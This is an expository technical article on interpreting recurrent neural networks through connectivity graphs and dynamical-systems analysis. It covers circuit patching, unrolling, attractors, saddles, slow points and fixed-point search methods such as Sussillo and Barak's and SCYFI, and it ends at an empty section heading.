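# Interpreting recurrent neural networks through connectivity graphs and dynamical systems analysis

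## Recurrent networks, their wiring and their dynamics

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that computes its state at each time step from the current input and its own previous state, using the same weights each time. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace the design to 1980s work on time series and describe it as a standard multilayer network plus time-delayed connections among the hidden units. Those connections let the network relate events that are far apart in a sequence, but they also make it hard to interpret because the computation runs through time as well as across units.

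Interpreting such a network means finding out what it computes and how its connections produce that computation. Researchers have attempted this for nearly as long as the networks have existed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that in 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the hidden states of a small RNN. He followed the path of those states as the network read a sentence word by word. In the 1990s, other researchers extracted finite-state automata from trained RNNs. In 2015 and 2016, two groups inspected individual units and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation.

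Several kinds of current systems are recurrent. Neuroscientists train RNNs on laboratory tasks and use the trained networks as hypotheses about brain circuits. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) treats these networks as dynamical systems that can be analyzed in the same way as neural recordings. Some game-playing agents, including a network that plans moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, carry a recurrent state from one move to the next. State-space language models compress the text so far into a state that they update with each token. Looped transformers apply one block of layers repeatedly before producing an output.

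### The update and the graph

In its general form the update is

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),$$

where $x(t)$ is the input and $h(t)$ is the hidden state, the vector of activations that the network carries from one step to the next. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, give the definition of "state" that matters here: the variables that, together with the present input, fix what happens next without any further knowledge of the past. For a gated network such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), the state therefore includes the internal cell state as well as the activations that the unit sends out. A feedforward network is the degenerate case, a map from input to output that carries nothing over.

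A common choice is $h(t+1) = \tanh(W h(t) + W_{in} x(t) + b)$, where tanh maps each unit's summed input into the range from −1 to 1. With $N$ units, each hidden state is a point in an $N$-dimensional state space, and a run of the network is a path through that space.

The recurrent weight matrix $W$ can also be read as a connectivity graph. Each unit is a node, and each nonzero entry $W_{ij}$ is an arrow from unit $j$ to unit $i$ with that weight. Many papers use this index order, including *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026). The graph generally has directed cycles, such as unit 1 exciting unit 2, which inhibits unit 1. The shortest possible cycle is a unit connected to itself. *On the Dynamics of a Recurrent Hopfield Network* (2015) specifies a whole network by a weight matrix and a list of thresholds, with every unit at either +1 or −1.

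### Circuits in networks without cycles

Most current methods for tracing a behaviour to parts of a network were developed on feedforward networks and on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer generating text feeds its output back in as input, but analysts usually study a single forward pass, which contains no loops.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit for such a pass as a subgraph of the model's directed acyclic computational graph. Its nodes are components, such as layers or attention heads (which move information between positions in the text), and its edges are the flow of information between them. A subgraph is a circuit for some behaviour if its parts jointly contribute to that behaviour.

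To find one, researchers intervene. They run the model on an input $x$, overwrite the activations of some set of components $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$, let the rest of the computation proceed, and record how far a performance measure $M$ has moved:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})).$$

If the reference value is zero or the component's average over a dataset, the intervention is called ablation, and it removes the component's contribution. If the value comes from a run on a different input, the intervention is called activation patching. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues call all three interventions patching.

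*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The measure is the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest. Researchers start at the output, patch each incoming edge with activations from similar sentences that don't favour any particular ending, keep the edges that matter, and repeat the process at the components those edges come from. An automated version of this search kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

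Researchers have not settled which reference value to use. One argument against zeros and averages is that they push the model into states it would never reach by itself, so the resulting damage may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Conmy and colleagues credit that argument to earlier work, but they prefer values from other runs because more interpretability projects have used them. Yet on two tiny transformers built to implement known algorithms, their search did poorly with values from other runs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

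Starting at the output and working back requires a graph without cycles, where every component has a definite set of predecessors that doesn't include itself. In a connectivity graph with loops, a unit can be its own ancestor.

### What recurrence changes

The standard remedy is to unroll the network by copying it once for each time step and redrawing each connection as an arrow from its source in one copy to its target in a later one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) formalize this in *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They label each edge of the cyclic graph with the number of time steps it crosses and require that no closed walk has a total delay of zero. The unrolled graph is therefore acyclic, because a loop in it would have to return to the time step where it started and so have a total delay of zero.

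Circuit methods therefore apply again, but to a much larger graph. Unrolling a fully connected network of 50 units for ten steps turns its 2,500 connections into 25,000 edges and its 50 nodes into 550. Those numbers are manageable, but there are $50^9$ paths, about two million billion, from a given unit at the first step to a given unit ten steps later. Paths also get longer with time. Zhang and colleagues measure this growth by a network's recurrent depth, the number of nonlinear transformations that the longest path gains per time step, and show that it depends only on the cycles in the graph. By this measure an RNN with several stacked layers is no deeper than a simple one, because both gain one transformation per step in the long run. The stack adds only a fixed number of transformations between input and output.

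The copies also share their weights. A single entry of $W$ appears as ten edges in the ten-step graph, so deleting the connection removes all ten. Removing its effect at step four alone requires intervening on the activations during a run. Deleting a connection and blocking its signal are therefore different experiments in a recurrent network, though they are nearly the same in a feedforward one.

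Then there is the matter of what a unit is for. In the tanh network a small change in unit $j$ now changes unit $i$ at the next step by a factor of

$$J_{ij} = \left(1 - h_i(t+1)^2\right) W_{ij}.$$

The matrix of these factors is the Jacobian. The weight in the formula is fixed, but the term in front of it depends on the activation of unit $i$. If the weight is 1, a change passes through at nearly full strength when the activation is near 0, but only about a tenth of it gets through when the activation is 0.95, near the top of its range. This momentary influence is the effective connectivity, and it can differ from step to step while $W$ stays the same.

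A unit's role can also change with the network's input. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* examines networks whose inputs are constant within each period of a task (stimulus, memory, response) but change between periods. In each period, the network acts as a separate dynamical system with its own resting states. A label like "memory unit" could therefore be accurate during the memory period but not during the response period.

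### One unit, one connection

Most of the vocabulary of dynamical systems fits into the smallest recurrent network there is, one unit connected to itself with weight $w$ and receiving no input:

$$h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t)).$$

Here is what it does from a starting value of 0.1, for four choices of $w$.

| Step | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
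| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.197 | −0.197 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.636 | −0.636 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.098 | 0.936 | −0.936 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.954 | 0.954 |

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input is held constant, so here it solves $h = \tanh(wh)$. With $w = 0.5$ the only solution is 0. The curve $\tanh(0.5h)$ never rises more steeply than 0.5, the straight line $h$ rises at 1, and they can't meet twice. With $w = 2$ the curve starts out steeper than the line and then flattens, so it crosses three times: at 0 and at about ±0.957. (In larger networks nobody can read the fixed points off a graph like this, and a numerical search takes over.)

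Whether the unit stays near a fixed point depends on the slope of the update there, $w(1 - h^2)$. Each step multiplies a small displacement by this slope. With $w = 2$, the slope at 0 is 2, so small displacements double at each step and the state moves away from 0. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so small displacements nearly vanish in a couple of steps. These two points are attractors, states to which nearby states converge. Every positive starting value converges to 0.957 and every negative one to −0.957. These two ranges of starting values are the attractors' basins.

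The unit stores one bit by keeping the sign of its starting value indefinitely. It loses the size, so runs that begin at 0.3 and at 0.9 are soon indistinguishable. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) bases its definition of long-term memory on this behaviour, equating remembering with staying inside an attractor. The forgetting also makes training harder. Pascanu and colleagues point out that when a change in an early state no longer affects a later one, the later state is close to converging on some attractor. The gradient that training relies on then shrinks towards zero.

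To be useful, a memory must be writable, so we add an input $v$, and the update becomes $\tanh(2h + v)$. While $v$ is between about −0.53 and 0.53, there are three fixed points and the unit keeps its bit. Outside that range, only one fixed point remains, because the other two have merged and disappeared. A sustained input of 0.6 leaves only the high state, and the unit moves to it from any starting point. A single-step pulse also works if it is strong enough. From −0.957, a pulse above about 1.92 makes the state positive, and the unit then moves to the high state without further input.

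*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) proves more generally that any tanh unit with a self-weight above 1 can act as a flip-flop. Some inputs set the unit, others reset it, and a range of inputs leaves its state unchanged. The width of that range determines how much noise the memory tolerates. A follow-up, *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024), shows that a unit with a self-weight between 0 and 1 has exactly one fixed point for any constant input.

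The change at $w = 1$ is a bifurcation, in which attractors appear, vanish or change character as a parameter varies. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that the same threshold holds for a unit that blends its old state with the new one through a gate, so the result isn't an artefact of simplifying the unit.

With more units the slope becomes the Jacobian matrix, evaluated at the fixed point, and the single multiplier becomes a set of eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks displacements along one particular direction. If its magnitude is below 1, displacements along that direction die out; above 1, they grow. A complex pair means that the state spirals. (For models in continuous time the test is different: the real part must be negative.)

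Adding a second, unconnected unit with weight 0.5 to the first unit, which has weight 2, gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5 at the point where both units are 0. Nearby states move away from this point along the first unit's axis and toward it along the second's, so the point is a saddle. A saddle sits on the border between basins, where a slight push determines which attractor the network ends in, and *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* notes that earlier work has linked saddles to decisions. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) reports exact or approximate saddles in every RNN it lists that was trained to sort user requests into seven classes.

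Replacing the first unit with a linear one of weight exactly 1, so that $h(t+1) = h(t)$, and keeping the second at 0.5 produces a line attractor. Every value of the first unit is then a resting state. The network returns to the line after a push away from it but stays at its new position after a push along it, so it can hold a graded quantity such as a running total. This memory is sensitive to the weight, and at 0.99 the unit loses nearly two thirds of its stored value in a hundred steps. Trained networks generally approximate the line with a row of slow points, where the state barely moves on the time scale of the task. The tanh unit with $w = 1$ behaves this way near 0, as the table shows, because its only true fixed point is 0 and the state approaches it very slowly. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found such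 a line in networks trained to judge whether reviews are favourable.

The last column of the table shows another kind of attractor. With $w = -2$, the unit overshoots 0 at each step and ends up alternating between 0.957 and −0.957. This is the smallest kind of limit cycle, a closed loop of states that attracts nearby states. The slope at 0 is −2, and the alternation begins when the slope falls below −1. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) maps where a pair of stable states appears and where oscillation begins in a closely related single neuron.

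### Two kinds of explanation

For the single unit, describing the flow of states and describing the wiring come to almost the same thing, because the slope at 0 simply is the weight. Two units are enough to pull them apart. Give each a self-connection of 1 and let each inhibit the other with weight −1:

$$h_1(t+1) = \tanh(h_1 - h_2), \qquad h_2(t+1) = \tanh(h_2 - h_1).$$

After one step the two units have opposite values, and each then follows $\tanh(2h)$, the same one-bit memory as before, with an unstable fixed point at zero and a stable one on either side. The eigenvalues at zero are 2 and 0, the same as for a unit with self-weight 2 next to a unit with no connections. Here, though, no self-connection exceeds 1, and removing the mutual inhibition makes the stored bit slowly fade.

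Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, distinguish two mechanisms that an explanation might provide. A dynamical mechanism describes how states flow, including where the attractors and saddles are and how inputs move the state among them. A circuit mechanism describes which connections produce that flow. In their judgment, the usual analysis of trained RNNs reveals the dynamical mechanism but leaves the circuit mechanism unknown. They consider this a substantive gap because a circuit mechanism predicts how changing the connections will affect behaviour, which experiments can test.

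A population of units can also produce the same flow. Let each of $N$ units have two numbers, $m_i$ and $n_i$, and set every connection to $W_{ij} = m_i n_j / N$, a matrix built from a single pair of vectors. The population then acts through one shared variable, and the average of the products $n_i m_i$ plays the role of $w$. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) analyses this case for large networks with normally distributed values. If the average product is below 1, there is one fixed point, at zero. If it is above 1, zero is unstable and there is an attractor on either side of it, although no individual connection looks like a memory.

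The same ambiguity occurs in real brains. Many animals have cells that track which way the head is pointing, and the joint activity of these cells moves around a ring of states. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, explain that models can produce nearly the same ring from excitation between neighbouring cells or from structured inhibition involving a second cell type. Researchers identified the mechanism in the fruit fly by mapping the wiring, which showed local excitation. In rodents, recordings show the ring but no strong recurrent connections between the head-direction cells, and the circuit is still unknown.

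Langdon and colleagues say that anatomical reconstructions narrow down the possible dynamics but don't determine which activity patterns arise. The pattern of connections clearly matters, though. According to *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits*, drawing the weights independently from a single bell curve makes all units in a very large network fluctuate on the same time scale, which real neurons don't do. The wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex departs substantially from that assumption.

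*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that simple dynamics imply a simple circuit. In the networks it studies, a few dimensions dominate the activity, while much more complicated connectivity supplies corrections that keep the computation accurate. The same units and connections take part in both the dominant activity and the corrections. An analyst who kept only the wiring behind the dominant activity could describe the attractors but would miss part of what makes the network good at its task.

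## Finding fixed points and linearising around them

Researchers use numerical search to find the fixed points of a network with hundreds or thousands of units. Many use the method from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013). Sussillo and Barak hypothesised that fixed points near a network's usual path, together with the roughly linear motion around each one, can reveal how the network does its task.

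### The search

Sussillo and Barak write the network in continuous time as $\dot{x} = F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the velocity of the state $x$ under a constant input. They then define

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2,$$

which is half the squared speed. It equals zero at fixed points and nowhere else, so finding fixed points becomes a matter of minimising $q$. In a discrete-time network, where $F$ gives the next state instead of a velocity, the change over one step takes its place. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), for example, minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}|h - F(h, 0)|^2$. The procedure goes as follows.

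1. Choose an input and hold it constant. For a memory that receives occasional pulses the usual choice is zero, since the analyst wants to know what happens between pulses.
2. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it passes through, and draw a random sample of them as starting states.
3. From each starting state, adjust the state (never the weights) to reduce $q$ until it stops falling. The gradient is $J^\top F$, where $J$ is the Jacobian.
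4. Discard end points where $q$ is above a chosen threshold, and merge those that lie very close together, because many runs arrive at the same place.
5. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each remaining point, and count the directions that grow.

Step 5 works because a small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point approximately obeys $\dot{\delta} = J\delta$. The solutions are sums of modes, each of which changes as $e^{\lambda t}$ for one eigenvalue $\lambda$, so a mode dies out if the real part of $\lambda$ is negative. In discrete time each mode changes as $\lambda^t$, so it dies out if the magnitude of $\lambda$ is below 1. An eigenvalue of 0.5 therefore means growth in continuous time but decay in discrete time. Simulating a continuous network in steps of length $\Delta t$ turns each $\lambda$ into $1 + \Delta t\,\lambda$, so with steps of 0.1 an eigenvalue of −1 becomes 0.9.

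For the tanh networks that Sussillo and Barak trained, the Jacobian is

$$J_{ij} = -\delta_{ij} + W_{ij}\left(1 - \tanh^2 x_j\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. It consists of the weights, each scaled by how responsive the sending unit is at that fixed point, minus a decay term on the diagonal.

### Why running the network isn't enough

Attractors don't require any of this, because the network will settle into one if it runs for long enough. Running the equations backwards finds repellers, the points that push states away in every direction. Saddles escape both methods, as a two-dimensional example from Sussillo and Barak shows:

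$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2.$$

Both velocities vanish at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½), and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At (1, ½) and (−1, −½) both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + \lambda - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$, which gives about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. A forward run that passes near it drifts away along the eigenvector for 0.37. Reversing time flips the signs of the eigenvalues, so a backward run leaves along the eigenvector for −1.37. In either direction, only a path that starts exactly on the curve leading into the saddle would reach it, and rounding error would soon push the path off that curve.

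Minimising $q$ doesn't have this problem. Near the origin $F$ is approximately $(x_2,\; x_1/2 - x_2)$, so

$$q \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[x_2^2 + (x_1/2 - x_2)^2\right].$$

The function $q$ has a local minimum at the saddle. The same is true at any fixed point whose Jacobian $J$ has no zero eigenvalue, because at a small displacement $\delta$ from the fixed point, $q$ is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}|J\delta|^2$, which rises in every direction whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. Sussillo and Barak started several minimisations from states on paths that pass near the saddle, and two of them ended at the saddle.

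They were particularly interested in saddles with many stable directions and only one or a few unstable ones, because such a point can draw in states from a large part of state space before those states diverge.

### A three-bit memory

For their first test on a trained network, Sussillo and Barak trained 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three input lines carries only occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its corresponding input and ignore the other two, giving eight combinations to remember. They drove the network through all the transitions between memories, sampled 600 states from those runs, and minimised $q$ starting from each state with no input.

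The search found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Two runs that start close to one of these saddles, but on opposite sides of it, end in different memories. The remaining two fixed points have four unstable directions each. Paths from these two seem to connect three memories, but Sussillo and Barak could not identify a use for them.

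The saddles' location suggests that they mediate switches between memories, but the network might switch by some other route. Sussillo and Barak tested this on the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by increasing the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until at some size it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The one-unit memory of the previous section behaves the same way, with the unstable point at 0 as the boundary. They showed this for only one transition, but varying the pulse is an intervention on the network, which makes it better evidence than the fixed points' locations alone.

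The network learned this arrangement in training. The network has 16 saddles, but only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit. Sussillo and Barak note that two memories can have more than one saddle between them. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) repeated the analysis on many networks with different architectures and reports a very similar layout across them, with eight stable fixed points for the memories and unstable ones that lead to nearby stable ones.

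### Oscillations far from any fixed point

An oscillating network can have fixed points even though it never settles at one, whereas a memory network spends most of its time at or near one. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to convert a constant input into a sine wave, using 51 input levels for 51 frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit time. Each level creates a different dynamical system, so they kept the input on while searching for fixed points. They found one in the middle of each loop traced by the network's activity, and each exists only when its input is on. The four slowest oscillations also had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside.

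At each of the 51 central points, 198 directions are stable and two are unstable. The two unstable eigenvalues form a complex pair $a \pm i\omega$. A state near the point therefore spirals outwards, with its distance from the point growing at rate $a$ as it turns at $\omega$ radians per unit time. For every input level, $\omega$ closely matched the frequency that the network had learned to produce.

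The match is surprising because the loops run far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak attributed it to the linear term in the expansion of $F$, which was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 loops. But the nonlinear terms must determine the size of each loop, because a linear spiral would grow forever.

### Slow points and ghosts

Minimising $q$ can also end at a point that isn't fixed. The search stops where $J^\top F = 0$, which is true at every fixed point but also where $J^\top$ maps a nonzero velocity $F$ to zero. Such points are local minima of $q$, where the state moves more slowly than anywhere nearby.

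Another small system from Sussillo and Barak shows how one arises:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

With $a = -0.3$ there is an attractor near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). As $a$ rises they approach each other, and at $a = 0$ they merge at (½, ½) and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. With $a = 0.3$ no fixed point remains, but $q$ still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where both velocities are −0.15 and the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. This minimum is called a ghost because nearby states collapse onto a single path and then drift slowly along it, as if the fixed point were still there.

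A ghost can do useful work as a timer. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, reduce the motion near one to a single equation, $\dot{\kappa} = r + \kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the position along the slow path and $r$ is a small positive number. Starting from $\kappa = 0$, the solution is $\sqrt{r}\tan(\sqrt{r}\,t)$, which escapes at $t = \pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. That is about 16 time units for $r = 0.01$ and 157 for $r = 0.0001$. A network that has to wait for a time $T$ before responding can therefore do so by bringing $r$ down to roughly $1/T^2$. An analyst who accepts only true fixed points would find nothing in such a network to explain the wait. (Dinc and colleagues reserve "ghost" for slow points where every direction other than the drift is stable. Sussillo and Barak use it more loosely, for local minima of $q$ in general.)

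The slow region can also be larger than a point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires holding two graded values for between 5 and 30 seconds. The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where someone building it by hand might have used a plane of fixed points. Each slow point had two eigenvalues near zero and 98 fast-decaying modes. Only two points on the sheet had a $q$ low enough to count as fixed, around $10^{-21}$, and Sussillo and Barak concede that even these might be ghosts. Whether the points are fixed or only slow makes no practical difference here, because the drift along the sheet takes hundreds of seconds and a trial lasts about thirty.

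Linearising at a slow point leaves a constant term, equal to the network's velocity at that point. The approximation is good only at intermediate distances from the point, where the linear term is larger than both the constant and quadratic terms. To test this approximation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, one per slow point, and always used the closest. These systems had to store each new pulse and move the previous one into second place. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing and 0.074 for moving. The second result is fairly rough, since it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1.

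### Choices that affect the result

Studies use very different thresholds on $q$. Sussillo and Barak set the optimiser's tolerance to $10^{-30}$ for the three-bit memory and the sine-wave generator. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts points below $10^{-10}$, and *JEDI* (2026) uses $10^{-15}$ for a task-trained network and $10^{-9}$ for motor-cortex recordings. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because $q$ depends on the units of time and on how each study scales it. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* divides the squared speed by the number of units instead of by two, so the same state in a 1,000-unit network has a $q$ 500 times smaller. A threshold relative to the network's own speed is easier to interpret. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation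 in recurrent neural networks* uses one, accepting a point only if its speed is orders of magnitude below the speeds of normal operation.

The threshold can also be too strict. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that a fixed point holds a state for infinite time, but training covers only finite times, so we should expect approximate fixed points. That paper lets the network run until it settles instead of minimising $q$, and a network that settles for too long may end up only in the most stable parts of an attractor. To decide how far to let it settle, the paper measured how accurately position could be decoded from the resulting states. Accuracy began to fall beyond a certain point, a sign that further settling led to irrelevant fixed points. Sussillo and Barak faced a similar trade-off with their 2,000 linear systems.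 A strict threshold improved each linear approximation but left parts of the sheet uncovered, and they chose $10^{-10}$.

No threshold fully separates fixed points from very slow points, and Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, argue that telling them apart requires mathematical analysis alongside the numerical search. They trained networks to add two numbers shown at different times. Each network's weight matrix came from a single pair of vectors, so one equation gave the exact velocity of one shared variable. One network they followed through training developed an approximate line attractor without any bifurcation. Across the 97 networks that learned the task, accuracy was strongly associated with how flat the velocity curve was, but not with the number of fixed points.

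The function $q$ generally has many local minima, and a search finds only those that lie downhill from its starting states. The 2020 sentiment study used 10,000 starting states and the high-rank study used 1,000. The rhythm-switching study used six for each rhythm, all close to the network's average activity, so it could easily have missed fixed points elsewhere. Sampling starting states from real runs favours points that matter for the task, but the search may then overlook attractors that the network would reach only under unusual inputs.

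Holding the input constant works well for pulses and steady cues but less well for language, where a new word arrives at every step and the network may never run for long with the zero input used to find the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak left time-varying inputs as a possible extension. One way to handle them is to multiply together the Jacobians from each step of an actual run.

The hardest case for the method is a network whose activity stays away from its fixed points. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated the number and positions of the fixed points in a standard model of a chaotic network, and found that the fixed points and the activity occupy separate shells of state space. A search of such a network could return many correct fixed points, but their Jacobians would describe places the activity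 doesn't visit. The sine-wave generator shows that distance alone doesn't rule out a linear account, but the account has to be checked, for instance by comparing the linear and quadratic terms along real runs.

### Training the network together with its linear account

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, identify two more problems. The search returns a collection of fixed points but provides no rule for choosing which one to linearise around at a given state. Errors also accumulate when the linear systems run on their own, so earlier work predicted only one step at a time and reset to the true state after each step.

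Their remedy is to train the RNN together with a companion system that is linear at each step. An auxiliary network looks at the companion's last state $a_{t-1}$ and proposes a point $e_t$ to expand around. The companion then moves according to

$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + B(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*),$$

where $J$ and $B$ are the derivatives of the RNN's own update with respect to its state and its input $u_t$, and $u^*$ is a reference input. The training loss has four parts. Two make the RNN and the companion each perform the task, a third pushes $e_t$ towards a fixed point of the RNN, and the last keeps the companion's states close to the RNN's.

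On a three-bit memory task with a 100-unit gated network, the companion's error when running unaided through whole trials was much lower than the standard method's error in single-step predictions. Smith and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The companion had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every time step of every trial, so a single linear system described the movement dynamics, which nobody could have assumed beforehand.

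The drawback is that joint training can change the network under study. On the three-bit task, the jointly trained network solved the task with different fixed points from an ordinary network. The fixed points also changed when joint training started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The change was small on the reaching data and on a task of adding up one of two noisy signals. Anyone who wants to explain an existing network should therefore compare its fixed points before and after joint training.

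Both approaches leave a theoretical problem with eigenvalues on the border between growth and decay. The Hartman-Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear approximation is qualitatively right near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue lies exactly on that border. Line attractors violate this condition by definition. Smith and colleagues say that this hasn't seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

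### Exact searches in piecewise-linear networks

Some networks allow an exact solution. If every unit uses the rectifier $\max(0, z)$, the network is linear as long as no unit changes sign. State space then divides into regions, one per pattern of signs, with a single linear system in each. Daniel Durstewitz's group in Mannheim works with networks of the form

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \max(0, z_{t-1}) + h,$$

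where $A$ is diagonal and $h$ is a constant. In a given region the fixed-point equation has the solution $z^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1}h$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. The solution counts only if its signs match the region that produced it. Otherwise it is a virtual fixed point, and the network has no fixed point in that region.

Two units are enough to show this. Each unit keeps half its value from one step to the next, receives a constant input of 1, and inhibits the other with weight −1.

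| Assumed signs | Solution | Signs match? | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, − | (2, −2) | yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −, + | (−2, 2) | yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| +, + | (0.67, 0.67) | yes | 1.5, −0.5 |
| −, − | (2, 2) | no | |

The network has two attractors and a saddle between them, and these are its only fixed points because every region has been checked. But a network with 20 rectified units has about a million regions, and one with 100 has about $10^{30}$.

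*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCYFI, an algorithm that avoids most of that work. It picks a region at random and solves for the fixed point. If the answer is virtual, it moves to the region where the answer lies and solves again. In the example, starting from (−, −) gives (2, 2), which lies in the (+, +) region, and solving there gives the saddle. The same procedure finds cycles of $k$ steps by guessing a sequence of $k$ regions. This is an advantage over minimising $q$ for single steps, because the state changes at every step of a cycle. In a network trained on the voltage of a rodent neuron, SCYFI found a 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spikes.

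Each point that SCYFI returns is exact, but the list may be incomplete. Eisenmann and colleagues tested it on networks in which they had planted a known fixed point. In the cases they consider reasonable, the number of regions searched grew no faster than polynomially with network size. They could prove strong results about its speed only under particular conditions on the weights.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives a method for finding every fixed point of a network whose connectivity has low rank. If the activity lies in a plane, each unit's threshold cuts that plane along a line, and the lines from 100 units divide it into at most 5,051 pieces. The method solves one system of equations per piece. In a network with 17 fixed points, SCYFI generally missed some of them when limited to the same number of matrix inversions. However, the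 number of pieces rises steeply with rank, so a full search may again take too much computation at moderate ranks.

Most theories of brain circuits are in continuous time, and *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to that case. SCYFI still works, with a different formula. To find limit cycles, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues solve for the times at which the state crosses from one region to the next and require it to return to where it started. The solution is exact, but the solver needs an initial guess at the sequence of regions. They also trained one network only on paths from the chaotic attractor of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and it still reproduced the system's fixed points.

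### From saddles to boundaries

To tell which attractor a starting state leads to, an analyst needs the whole basin boundary, which consists of all the states that converge to the saddle, and not just the saddle's location. In the two-unit example, the boundary is the diagonal where both units are equal, and whichever unit starts higher stays higher.

Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace such boundaries in piecewise-linear networks. They start at the saddle with the directions whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, follow sample points backwards in time into neighbouring regions, fit a new piece of the boundary there, and repeat. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options, the two attractors lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so disturbances of about the same size would overturn either choice. The method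 requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, which they encourage with an extra term during training. It can't construct the infinitely folded boundaries that occur in chaotic systems, or find any boundary whose saddle the earlier search missed.

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, locate whole boundaries by training a deep network to approximate a function $\psi$ of the state that grows at a constant exponential rate along every path and equals zero exactly on the boundary. Near the saddle of the first two-dimensional example, such a function is approximately $x_1 + 0.73\,x_2$. States where it is positive go to (1, ½), and states where it is negative go to (−1, −½). They use these functions to design the best push for moving a system from one basin to another, which an experimenter could try on real neurons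 by stimulating them with light.

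## Inferring the computation from the attractors

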